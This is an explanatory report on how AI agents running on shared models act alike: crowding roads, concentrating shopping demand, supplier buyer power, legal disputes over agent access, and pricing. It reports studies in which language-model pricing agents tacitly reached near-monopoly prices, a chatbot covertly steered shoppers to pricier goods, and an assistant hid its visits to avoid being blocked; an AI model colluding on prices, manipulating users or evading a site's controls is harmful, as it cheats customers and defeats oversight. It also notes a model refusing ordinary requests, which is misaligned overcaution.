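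Under both broadcasts, people took the emptier road 51% of the time on average, but some usually followed the broadcast and others usually did the opposite. Among people who got the warning, the share of days each person spent on the emptier road had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, compared with about 9 expected from chance if everyone had the same tendency. For the agents, the standard deviation was 3 points, which is what chance would produce among identical agents. People's habits were also stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and second halves of the game, compared with 0.23 for the agents.

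This resembles Arthur's bar, where different forecasting rules keep attendance near the threshold. But the experiment doesn't prove that variety kept the roads balanced, because people also differed from the agents in other ways. For example, they played for money, and they weren't told to anticipate one another.

In 24 more groups, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI, but not how many or which ones.

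| Group of 20 | Agents' average trip | People's average trip | Group average | People taking the emptier road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | | 62 minutes | 62 minutes | 51% |
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 65% |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 67 minutes | 57 minutes | 62 minutes | 83% |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 80 minutes | 44 minutes | 71 minutes | 91% |
| 20 agents | 96 minutes | | 96 minutes | |

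People adapted as they played. In the groups with 15 agents, they took the emptier road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten. They didn't need to know much about the agents. Asked afterward what share of the players had been AI, they guessed 63% on average when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%. They could find the emptier road by keeping to one that had been fast, without trying to exploit the agents.

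With ten or fewer agents, this adaptation kept the group average close to 60 minutes. With 15 agents, the five people could do little more to reduce the crowding. If all 15 agents take one road, that road takes at least 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes, whatever the people do. If all five people take the other road, their trips take 40 minutes. The actual results were close to this limit. The agents' trips were still shorter than the 96 minutes they would have taken in a group made up only of agents. But anyone who delegated the choice to an agent spent 36 minutes more on the road than someone who chose for themselves.

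The split was more uneven with 15 agents than with five in all eight sets of groups that the researchers compared. However, they recruited people for some of these sets during the same sessions, so the eight results are not fully independent.

### Language models in the El Farol game

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested language models in a small version of Arthur's problem. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, saw recent attendance, and had personalities such as cautious or optimistic. An agent won a round by requesting the resource when there was enough for everyone who asked, or by holding back when there wasn't enough.

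With four agents and capacity for two, demand exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds for large models and 53.8% for small ones. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the figure would have been 31.25%. The comparison between large and small models is uncertain because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how the researchers added randomness.

As in the road experiment, the language models crowded more than random choice would. The results don't show that running on the same model was the cause, since each size category included models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the agents' choices correlated, but the rules themselves encourage overload. In equilibrium, four self-interested players randomizing independently would each make a request about 65% of the time, and together they would exceed capacity in 57% of rounds.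 The small models did slightly better. Independent agents that made requests 74% of the time would match the large models' overload rate.

Among three agents with the optimistic personality and capacity for one, demand exceeded capacity in 89% of rounds. The agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, and the problem, as with the warned commuters, was their average demand. In an earlier simulation, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents that could talk to one another did better. According to Mori and Johnson, the agents' attendance settled only slightly above the threshold.

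In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten agents play a version of the El Farol game for 20 rounds. All ten ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that anyone can download. They varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see, from none to all. Groups tended to do worse as agents saw more. The agents tended to avoid what they had seen others choose, so seeing the same history could make them all avoid the same option.

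Identical agents can cause fewer overloads than varied ones. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied seven agents competing for a limited resource. A mix of small models that learned from experience did best only when there was capacity for more than half of the agents. When capacity was scarcer, identical agents had the fewest overloads, but each of these agents tossed a coin weighted to match the capacity instead of consulting a language model. The result therefore favors well-chosen randomness over both a mix of models and a single shared one.

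### Slower changes and different inputs

One possible remedy, drawn from the minority game, is to let only part of a crowd move at a time. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, each of the 47 would switch with a probability of 22/47, or about 47%. About 22 would move, leaving around 25 on each road.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) applies a similar idea to simulated traffic. When language models made the whole routing decision, traffic kept fluctuating and didn't reliably approach equilibrium. In the paper's method, the model only judges which routes have worked well. A fixed rule then raises the probabilities of those routes in steps that shrink over time, and each simulated traveler's route is drawn at random from these probabilities. On three test networks, traffic quickly settled close to equilibrium.

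Agents can also spread out if each of them sees something different. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this with two computer servers. Unlike the two roads, the servers were unequal, as server A could handle six jobs and server B two. Nine agents each had one job left and one chance to submit it. All nine saw the same correct record showing that A was working again after a failure.

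In four of the five models tested, all or nearly all the agents that made a choice picked A, so only about six jobs were done when eight were possible. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. The outcome was also not an equilibrium, because an agent on A had a six in nine chance of success but would have been certain to find room by switching to B. Telling agents how many others were competing did not reliably help.

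The researchers then added a random number to each agent's request, without saying what it was for. Completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In a follow-up test, they distributed the same set of numbers in two ways. Sol's groups completed 5.1 jobs when all nine agents in a group got the same number and 7.25 when each agent got a different one. The overall share of agents choosing A was nearly the same in both cases.

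The random number came from outside the model, like the delays that keep retries apart, which matters because language models are bad at choosing randomly on their own. Supplying a number didn't work for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every job to A, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests that contained a number. Haiku did spread its jobs when the instructions specified exactly which numbers meant A and which meant B. Even then, the number of agents sent to each server varied by chance. To complete eight jobs every time, the agents would need assigned servers or a second chance to submit after seeing which server had room.

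## Shopping agents that pick the same products

An online shop with limited stock is a congestion game. Unlike the two identical roads, its products differ in price and quality, so agents may pick the same product on its merits as well as out of habit.

### A mock shop with eight products

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES. An agent searches for a type of product, such as a fitness watch or a stapler, and gets a page of eight listings in two rows of four. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight types of product. The researchers tell the agent that the customer has no particular requirements and ask it to pick what would suit a typical person, which leaves the choice to the model.

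In one experiment, the researchers changed only the order of the listings. They ran it 1,000 times for each type of product and counted how often each model chose each listing. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. A model with no preference among the watches would choose each one 12.5% of the time. The models never chose some brands of stapler.

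The Fitbit may have been popular partly because it was a good product at a fair price. But all three models chose from the same eight watches, so quality and price alone can't explain why one model picked it nearly twice as often as the other two did.

These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. On a later poster, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again reported that different models favored different products and that demand could concentrate on a few sellers.

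Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) covers current models, but it records what they recommend, not what they buy. It put 161 buying questions, each in six phrasings and each about a different product category, to seven combinations of model and software. In 28 categories, one product was the dominant first choice across all the models, so spreading users over more model providers would do little to spread demand there. In others the models disagreed, sometimes favoring their own makers' products. For example, Anthropic's models tended to recommend Claude Code to programmers, and OpenAI's tended to recommend Codex.

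### How the experiment separates price, position and badges

In a real shop, a product with an "Overall Pick" badge is probably a good one, so you can't tell from its sales how much the badge helped. Allouah and colleagues therefore assigned badges and other features at random. They made 500 versions of the page for each type of product and shuffled the listings in each one. They also multiplied every price by a random factor, which left about two-thirds of prices between 26% below and 35% above the original. They moved each rating up or down by as much as 80% of its distance from five stars, and changed the number of reviews. On each page, one to four listings got a "Sponsored" tag, one of the others got "Overall Pick," and another got a notice that only a few were left.

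Since chance decided which listing got which feature, any consistent difference in how often agents chose it was an effect of the feature. To measure these effects, the researchers gave each listing a score:

Score = position effect + badge effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + the product's own appeal

Chance of choosing a listing = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all eight listings

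Economists call this a conditional logit model. The researchers found the values that best fit each model's choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a listing's score, which multiplies its weight by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A listing with a 10% chance of being picked has a weight of 10 against a combined 90 for the other seven. With the badge, its weight rises to 29, so its chance rises to about 24%.

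The table shows how likely an agent is to choose a listing that would otherwise have a 10% chance of being chosen. Allouah and colleagues report every row except price, which is calculated from the published values.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price cut of 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
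| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The badge helps a listing far more than a 10% price cut does, so a shop that awards it to one listing can shift the choices of many agents at once. Sellers can also gain sales by rewriting their descriptions to suit a particular model.

Price matters much more when nothing else differs. In another test, the eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the cheaper one at least 99% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 91% of the time. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose it only 36% of the time. The newer models got their customers a better deal, but they also made the same choice much more often. If 10,000 agents shopped this way, a 1% discount could send nearly all of them to the same seller.

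### Where the listing appears and who answers first

All three models favored the top row. GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. The published values imply that if all eight listings were identical, the top row would get 74% of GPT-4.1's choices, 77% of Claude's and 59% of Gemini's. The best single position would get 37% with GPT-4.1, 27% with Claude and 20% with Gemini.

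An equal mix of the three models would spread demand across the columns but not between the rows. No position would get more than about 21%, but the top row would still get 70%. The experiment that produced the 45% figure shuffled the listings, which averaged out these position effects. In a shop that shows everyone the same page, position would concentrate demand further if the favorite product were at the top, or spread it if the favorite were at the bottom.

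When the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favored the first item and Gemini the third, so the bias doesn't come from the page's visual layout. Telling the agents to ignore position reduced the bias only slightly.

Allouah and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, varied the amount of reasoning in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more listings than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down the page, but the effect was smaller. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle.

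A product's position affected the final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. Current agents that reason more may therefore have less position bias than those in ACES. But they could still all choose the same product if they all judge it the best.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that changes to a shopping website swayed agents far more than people. Their software altered pages before an agent saw them, changing prices, ratings and the order of products. It also added nudges, such as an expert's endorsement or a claim that many others had bought the product. In more than 80,000 experiments with 17 models, all of these changes substantially shifted agents' choices. This is compatible with Wadi and Ma's result that page position affects agents less than people, because that result concerns which listings shoppers inspected, not which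 they bought.

When sellers send offers directly to agents, the order of arrival also matters. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents requested offers from the agents of businesses such as Mexican restaurants. Every model they tested strongly favored the first offer it received, which gave fast responders an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as the advantage from better quality. Human sellers slow down as inquiries pile up, which gives others a chance to answer first, but an automated seller might answer 1,000 inquiries as quickly as one and so be first for almost every customer.

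If an agent picks whichever option is listed first, its choices reveal little about how it weighs price against quality. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, therefore checks whether the order of the options affects a model's choices before measuring its preferences.

### When the favorite sells out

Suppose 10,000 agents running on the same model each want to buy a fitness watch at about the same time. The shop has eight comparable watches and stocks 1,500 of each, or 12,000 in all. If each agent chose independently and was equally likely to pick any watch, each watch would get about 1,250 orders, with a standard deviation of about 33, and none would sell out.

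Now suppose 45% of the agents choose the same watch, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, and the rest divide evenly among the other seven. The favorite gets 4,500 orders and sells out, so 3,000 agents have to choose again. The other watches get about 786 orders each, which leaves 714 of each in stock.

What happens next depends on how similar the agents' second choices are. If 45% of the 3,000 agents choose the same watch, it gets 1,350 orders for its 714 remaining units and sells out too. The 636 agents that miss out choose again, and this time there is enough stock for all of them. If all 3,000 agents make the same second choice, and the same choice every time after that, four more watches sell out, one after another.

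| How agents choose after missing out | Turned away in the second round | Rounds until every agent has a watch | Watches that sell out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly among the watches left | None | 2 | 1 |
| 45% share a new favorite | 636 | 3 | 2 |
| All share a new favorite | 2,286 | 6 | 5 |

The ACES results don't show which row is most realistic. The conditional logit model assumes that when a product disappears, its buyers divide among the remaining products in proportion to those products' existing shares, which would mean an even split here. But agents that chose the first watch for its brand or high rating might all look for the same quality in the next one.

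In this example, every customer gets a comparable watch, so the harm to customers is mostly delay. Sellers are harmed more, since two equally good watches can have very different sales. Customers would be worse off if the shop had only 1,000 of each watch. With 8,000 watches in all, 2,000 customers would go without one no matter what their agents chose, and more would miss out if agents gave up after one or two failed attempts.

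Staggering the orders prevents most failed attempts, as it did with the clinic's appointments, but it doesn't change how many agents would choose the favorite. Mixing models would help somewhat, but if the agents were divided equally among the three ACES models, about 32% would still choose the Fitbit, more than twice as many agents as there are units in stock.

A shop could also order more of the favorite. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 45% chance of choosing it, total demand will almost always be between 4,350 and 4,650, so the shop can plan for it easily. Stock is more likely to run out when the favorite changes suddenly, for example because a badge moves to another listing or the company updates the model. Predictable demand on this scale could also help the company supplying the agents bargain with sellers.

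### Whether personal instructions spread demand

Real customers rarely ask for something that would suit a typical person. They have budgets, favorite brands and past purchases, and an agent that took these into account might choose differently for each of them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents make it easier to find out what people want, which should make this tailoring more common.

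The experiments support part of this argument. Allouah and colleagues asked agents for a particular color or brand, or for a product within a budget, when only one of the eight listings qualified. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose that listing, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on color, 3.8% of the time. Cherep and colleagues found that agents treated a stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a fixed rule.

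A fixed rule leads agents to different products only if their customers want different things. If thousands of people set a limit of $50 and only three watches cost less, their agents have fewer products to choose from and may pick the same ones more often than before. Allouah and colleagues also told agents to ignore position and put price first, which made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" badge. But if every customer gave that instruction, their agents would tend to pick the same few cheapest products.

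In the watch example, suppose some customers give instructions that lead to a single watch, and that these customers divide evenly among the eight. The other customers leave the choice to the model. If x is the share who give specific instructions, the favorite's share of orders is

0.45(1 − x) + 0.125x

If half the customers give specific instructions, the favorite watch still gets about 29% of orders, which is 2,875 orders for 1,500 watches. About 92% of customers would have to give specific instructions to bring its share down to 15%, the most the stock can cover. A small group of customers with no strong preferences can therefore cause a stockout if their agents all favor the same watch.

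The effect of purchase history is harder to assess because ACES agents had no access to it. A record of past purchases is also much vaguer than a request for a pink stapler. It may lead agents to pick different shoes or books for different customers, but do little for someone buying a first washing machine.

### What real purchases can add

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. The ACES agents said which product they would buy but never completed an order, and they couldn't open product pages, read reviews or go back to compare. Bansal and colleagues invented their customers and businesses. Wadi and Ma used data from real shoppers, but only for the human side of their comparison.

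Agents can now make real purchases, but there is little public data on what they choose. OpenAI announced a service for buying products inside ChatGPT in September 2025. As of mid-2026, according to the State of AI Report's *agentic commerce* page, retailers had not yet published firm figures on purchases completed by agents. When they do, the figures might show only total sales and not each product's share.

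Some shopping tools leave the choice of product to the customer. Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* describes a service that phones nearby stores to ask whether they have a product and what it costs, then sends the customer the answers. Checking stock could prevent failed orders, but it doesn't show which products agents prefer.

A retailer could measure the concentration directly by recording which orders came from agents and, where possible, which model each agent used. People also tend to buy bestsellers, so the retailer could compare the agents' orders with people's orders for the same products on the same days to see whether agents concentrate demand more.

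## The buying power of companies that supply shopping agents

If thousands of shopping agents tend to choose the same watch, the company that supplies the agents can offer their orders to the watch's maker in return for a lower price, or threaten to send those orders to a rival. Economists call this buyer power, the ability of a large buyer, or of someone who directs many buyers, to get better terms from sellers.

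### Algorithmic consumers

In *Algorithmic Consumers*, the legal scholars Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) used the title term for software that decides what to buy for people and then buys it. In one of their examples, a program detects that a pet's food is running low, factors in the animal's needs and likely price changes, and orders more without asking the owner.

Shopping agents can compare far more offers than a person has time for and read contract terms that most people skip. They can also wait for a better price. Farecast, an early forecasting tool, predicted changes in airfares with more than 70% accuracy. Agents can pool demand by negotiating for many users at once.

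Pooling also hides individual buyers from the seller. A bookseller might charge a law professor more than a student for the same textbook, but it can't do this if both buy through one group. The professor then pays less, but the student may lose a discount.

### How many small buyers come to act like one

Gal and Elkin-Koren described buying groups that are set up deliberately. Agents with a shared policy can have some of the same effect without any agreement among their users. Allouah and colleagues found that some agents almost always choose the cheapest of several identical products, even when it costs only 1% less. A seller that charged 1% more than its rivals would lose nearly all of these agents, so it would have to match the lowest price even though nobody had negotiated.

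A shared policy can also weaken buyers. Price mattered much less when the products differed. The published values imply that a 10% price increase on the watch Claude Sonnet 4 chose most often would reduce its share only from 45% to about 41%. Its maker could therefore raise the price and take in slightly more revenue from fewer sales.

A company can bargain with sellers only if it can move demand elsewhere. The company that supplies shopping agents can do this by changing their instructions or the list of sellers they consider. It may not be the company that trained the model. For example, two booking services that use the same model each negotiate only for their own users. Neither can credibly threaten to move customers who have asked for a particular brand, because those customers wouldn't accept another.

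### When size lowers the price

Large buyers don't always get better prices. The economists Tasneem Chipty and Christopher Snyder showed in 1999 that the effect of size on bargaining depends on how the seller's profit changes with volume. Size helps if each additional sale adds less profit than the one before, because losing 40% of sales then costs the seller more per sale than losing 1%.

Suppose a hotel has sold all 100 of its rooms at $150 each. If a guest leaves, the hotel can fill the room from a waiting list, but the first person on the list will pay only $148, the second $146, and so on. Losing one guest costs the hotel $2, but losing 40 costs it $2 + $4 + … + $80 = $1,640, or $41 per guest.

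Suppose also that guests can get an equally good room elsewhere for $150, and that the two sides split any gain from a deal evenly. A guest who negotiates alone will pay up to $150 and the hotel will accept as little as $148, so they agree on $149. Forty guests who negotiate separately each get this price, because in each negotiation the hotel expects to keep the other 39. But if one company negotiates for all 40, the hotel will accept as little as $109 per room, and they agree on $129.50.

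| Guests in one negotiation | Hotel's loss per guest if they all leave | Discount per room | Total discount per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| 10 | $11 | $5.50 | $55 |
| 40 | $41 | $20.50 | $820 |

The discount grows because the hotel is full and would have to offer lower and lower prices to replace each additional guest it lost. If it had no waiting list, every lost guest would cost it the same amount, and a group would get no better price per room than a single guest.

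A large buyer can even be at a disadvantage when the seller has high fixed costs. Suppose a tour bus costs $600 to run, whether it carries one passenger or 40, and each of 40 passengers would pay up to $30. The bus will run with or without any one passenger, so the operator would accept almost nothing from a passenger who negotiates alone. If they split the difference, the passenger pays $15. When one company negotiates for all 40, the operator can cancel the trip and save $600 if the talks fail, so it needs at least $15 per passenger. Splitting the difference then gives a price of $22.50. Chipty and Snyder found that larger cable television companies in the United States were in a weaker position to bargain with channels.

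Agents can also get discounts that are too small to be worth a person's time. A traveler would be unlikely to spend half an hour negotiating to save $1. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents can run many negotiations at once and start them much earlier, for example by discussing a summer rental more than a year ahead.

### Who keeps the discount

The hotel earns $129.50 per room whether it charges the guest that price or charges $150 and pays the agents' supplier $20.50, but the guest saves money only in the first case.

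Human agents often charge a percentage of the sale, but software costs little to copy, so Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less power to charge high prices. A supplier might charge a subscription, bundle its agent with a phone or a delivery service, or offer it for free and earn money from advertising. Bishop (2026) wrote in *Amazon's fight with Meta* that how money would change hands was still an open question about shopping agents in September 2026.

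If sellers pay a commission, the supplier's interests can conflict with the user's. A 10% commission is worth $15 on a $150 room but only $12.95 on a $129.50 room, so the supplier loses $2.05 each time it gets a user the discount. If two similar hotels charge $150, and one pays a 10% commission while the other pays 15%, the supplier earns $7.50 more by sending a guest to the second, even if the guest would slightly prefer the first. Sellers might also pay to appear at the top of an agent's list. Charging users a flat subscription instead removes these incentives, unless the supplier also takes money from sellers.

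Zac and Gal tested how chatbot advice affects what people spend. They gave 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search, and the others got help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products.

People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the chatbot that steered shoppers, averaging more than one euro, or about 7% of the budget. The purchases had similar customer ratings, although ratings are only a rough measure of quality. The participants did not notice the steering.

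Even the ordinary chatbots increased spending, so users can spend more even when no one has paid to make that happen. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the chatbots' preference for established brands, whereas Amazon's search favors bestsellers. But the participants made the final choice themselves. An agent that makes the purchase could steer users more, because they might never see the alternatives. It could also steer them less if they had told it to find the lowest price.

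### Agents from the platform and agents from outside

Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom worked for Amazon when they wrote their chapter, distinguish two kinds of agent. A "bowling-shoe" agent comes from the platform where the user is shopping, much as a bowling alley rents shoes to its customers. A "bring-your-own" agent works for the user across platforms.

A platform's own shopping agent is easy to use and may have access to better data, but the platform can design it to favor its own interests. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* explains that such an agent may never show the user a competitor's product. The agent also can't threaten to shop elsewhere. The platform can still use it to make the sellers on its site compete on price, but the platform then decides whether shoppers get any of the savings.

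An agent that doesn't come from the shop itself can compare shops and leave, which gives it more bargaining power. But few people will build their own agents, so most of these will also come from companies with their own interests.

Amazon is both a retailer and a supplier of shopping agents. It offers a shopping chatbot, Rufus, and in 2025 it began testing Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites for customers using Amazon's app. According to PPC Land, Amazon changed its website's instructions to automated visitors in August 2025 to keep out bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. That October, its chief executive said the company was talking to possible outside partners.

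### Disputes over access

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, but Perplexity didn't label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon argues that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity replied that Amazon cared more about showing customers ads and sponsored results.

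In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents on Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a federal law against computer hacking. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then canceled the order on August 4.

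In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Smith explained the court's view that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, because Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Smith limited the ruling to the hacking laws and the facts of this case, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

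On September 10, the appeals court left this ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach. In an amended complaint of September 21, it relies on contract law and also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, objecting that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

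International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports that the largest US banks followed between October 2 and October 21, restricting agents' access to customer accounts. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said his bank would do so to keep out "rogue agents," which he warned could number in the thousands. Citigroup and Bank of America also imposed restrictions.

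Security is a concern when software can spend or move a customer's money, but these companies also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. In September, shares in JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo fell more than 3% within days as investors worried that Muse would help people find cheaper providers. The banks also risked losing deposits. Restricting agents would protect a company against both security problems and lost business, so the restriction alone doesn't show which concern motivated it.

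### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly covers agreements between competitors and abuses of market power. People who independently choose the same shopping agent haven't made an agreement with one another. Even when buyers deliberately join forces, the law mostly allows it, according to Gal and Elkin-Koren.

Under 1996 guidance written for health care, US antitrust agencies generally assumed that a buying group helped competition if it made less than 35% of all purchases of a product. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, but the figure still gives a sense of scale. A company whose agents made 60% of all purchases by AI agents would reach 35% of total purchases only once AI agents made about 58% of them.

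Shared purchasing tools carry more risk when the buyers compete with each other. Suppose two restaurant chains order ingredients through the same agent. The company that supplies the agent can see both chains' orders, and the chains could use the agent to coordinate prices or menus as well as purchases. Ordinary shoppers don't compete in this way, so the concern applies mainly to businesses.

A powerful supplier could also harm competition on its own. It could forbid sellers from offering lower prices to anyone else, a rule known as price parity. A new agent that charged sellers smaller commissions then couldn't offer its users cheaper products, so it would struggle to attract them. The supplier could also pressure sellers not to deal with rival agents. If it forced prices down too far, sellers might invest less in improving their products.

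Exclusion can be hard to detect. In one of Gal and Elkin-Koren's examples, the most efficient seller offers a product only in certain quantities, and the agent's settings rule out packages of that size, even though the user wouldn't mind them. A language model might similarly rank a seller too low without anyone intending it. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect competition to discourage deliberate exclusion, because an agent that misses good offers is worth less to its users. The incentive to avoid exclusion is weaker if the agent's supplier also sells its own products.

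### What limits a supplier's power

Rival agents reduce buyer power by dividing the demand. If two companies each represent 20 of the hotel's 40 guests and negotiate separately, each gets a discount of $10.50 per room instead of $20.50. Guests could still be better off, because competition gives each company a reason to pass on its discount, while a single company might keep all of the larger one. But competition has this effect only if users can tell which agent gets them the better deal, and the people in Zac and Gal's experiment didn't notice when a chatbot steered them.

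A seller can also block the agents, as Amazon did. How well this works depends on how many users would return without their agents. If the hotel blocks the company that represents 40 guests, and 30 of them book for themselves at $150, the hotel has to replace only ten guests, at a cost of $110 instead of $1,640. Since both sides know this, the company can get a discount of only about $1.40 per room for its 40 users. A store that people visit out of habit can resist agents much more easily than a hotel that travelers see as interchangeable with its neighbors.

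Sellers can also use agents, which can negotiate as patiently as the buyers' agents. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect each side to look for weaknesses in the other's software. Shahidi and colleagues add that sellers may make their prices harder to compare, or charge each customer a different price based on what the customer's agent reveals. Pooled purchases make personal prices harder to set, but competing sellers can still use agents that run on the same model and set similar prices.

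## Pricing and negotiating agents that respond alike

Suppose two shops sell similar headphones, and each asks the same AI model what to charge. Each shop gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep their prices high. If the model tends to give them the same answer, they can end up at the high price as if they had agreed on it, even though they never contact each other.

### Two sellers and one model

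In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) analyze this situation as a game. The table uses one set of profits that fits their model. Each cell lists the first seller's profit, then the second's.

| | Second seller charges high | Second seller charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller charges high** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **First seller charges low** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

A seller does best by charging the low price, whichever price the other seller charges. Two self-interested sellers that meet once should therefore both charge the low price and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each if both had charged the high price.

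Suppose each of two sellers gets a high-price recommendation from the model half the time. If the two recommendations are independent, both sellers charge the high price in 25% of rounds. If they are perfectly correlated, both do so in 50% of rounds. For a correlation r in between, the figure is (1 + r)/4, or 32.5% at r = 0.3.

The sellers' average profit is 2.5 whether the recommendations are independent or perfectly correlated, so correlation alone doesn't raise it. But correlation hurts customers who compare prices, because they find at least one low price in only 50% of rounds when the recommendations are perfectly correlated, compared with 75% when they are independent.

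### When the model learns from the sellers' results

Correlation also changes which price seems to work better. With independent recommendations, a seller earns 2.25 on average when it charges high and 2.75 when it charges low. With perfectly correlated recommendations, it earns 3 when it charges high and 2 when it charges low. A provider that retrained the model on these results would push prices down if the recommendations were independent and up if they were perfectly correlated.

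In Cao and Hu's model, the AI favors the high price in a share h of rounds, and each seller's recommendation matches what the AI favors with probability f:

Chance that both charge high = hf² + (1 − h)(1 − f)²

The provider regularly retrains the AI, raising h if high prices earned more than low ones and lowering it if they earned less. With the profits in the table, prices always fall to the competitive level if f is below about 79%. Above that, the outcome depends on the starting value of h. At f = 90%, an AI that initially favors the high price in more than about 8% of rounds ends up favoring it in 92%, and both sellers then charge the high price in about 75% of rounds.

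Sellers raise f when they set the temperature near zero to get consistent advice. Once the AI leans toward high prices, retraining it less often also makes those prices more likely, because each retraining then uses a larger batch of data, which contains less noise. According to a revised version of the paper, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, prices become more competitive if sellers use different providers or follow the advice less closely.

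This is a theory, and it requires the provider to learn from the sellers' results. Cao and Hu point out that several providers train on users' conversations by default, and that sellers signal that the advice works by continuing to follow it. But a few shops' prices would be a tiny part of a general model's training data, so the loop seems more plausible for a specialized pricing tool.

### Pricing experiments with language models

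Language models can also reach high prices without retraining. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or revealing that the competitor was software. The agents couldn't communicate.

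The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermined profit. The other pointed out that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium for a single period. With the profit reminder, prices were substantially higher and profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. The table gives averages for the second version and for two later sets of runs. Each unit cost 1 to make.

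| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same reminder, told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, reminded about profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Preferring earlier profits had almost no effect, although it should make undercutting more attractive. The tendency persisted in the February 2026 runs with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model.

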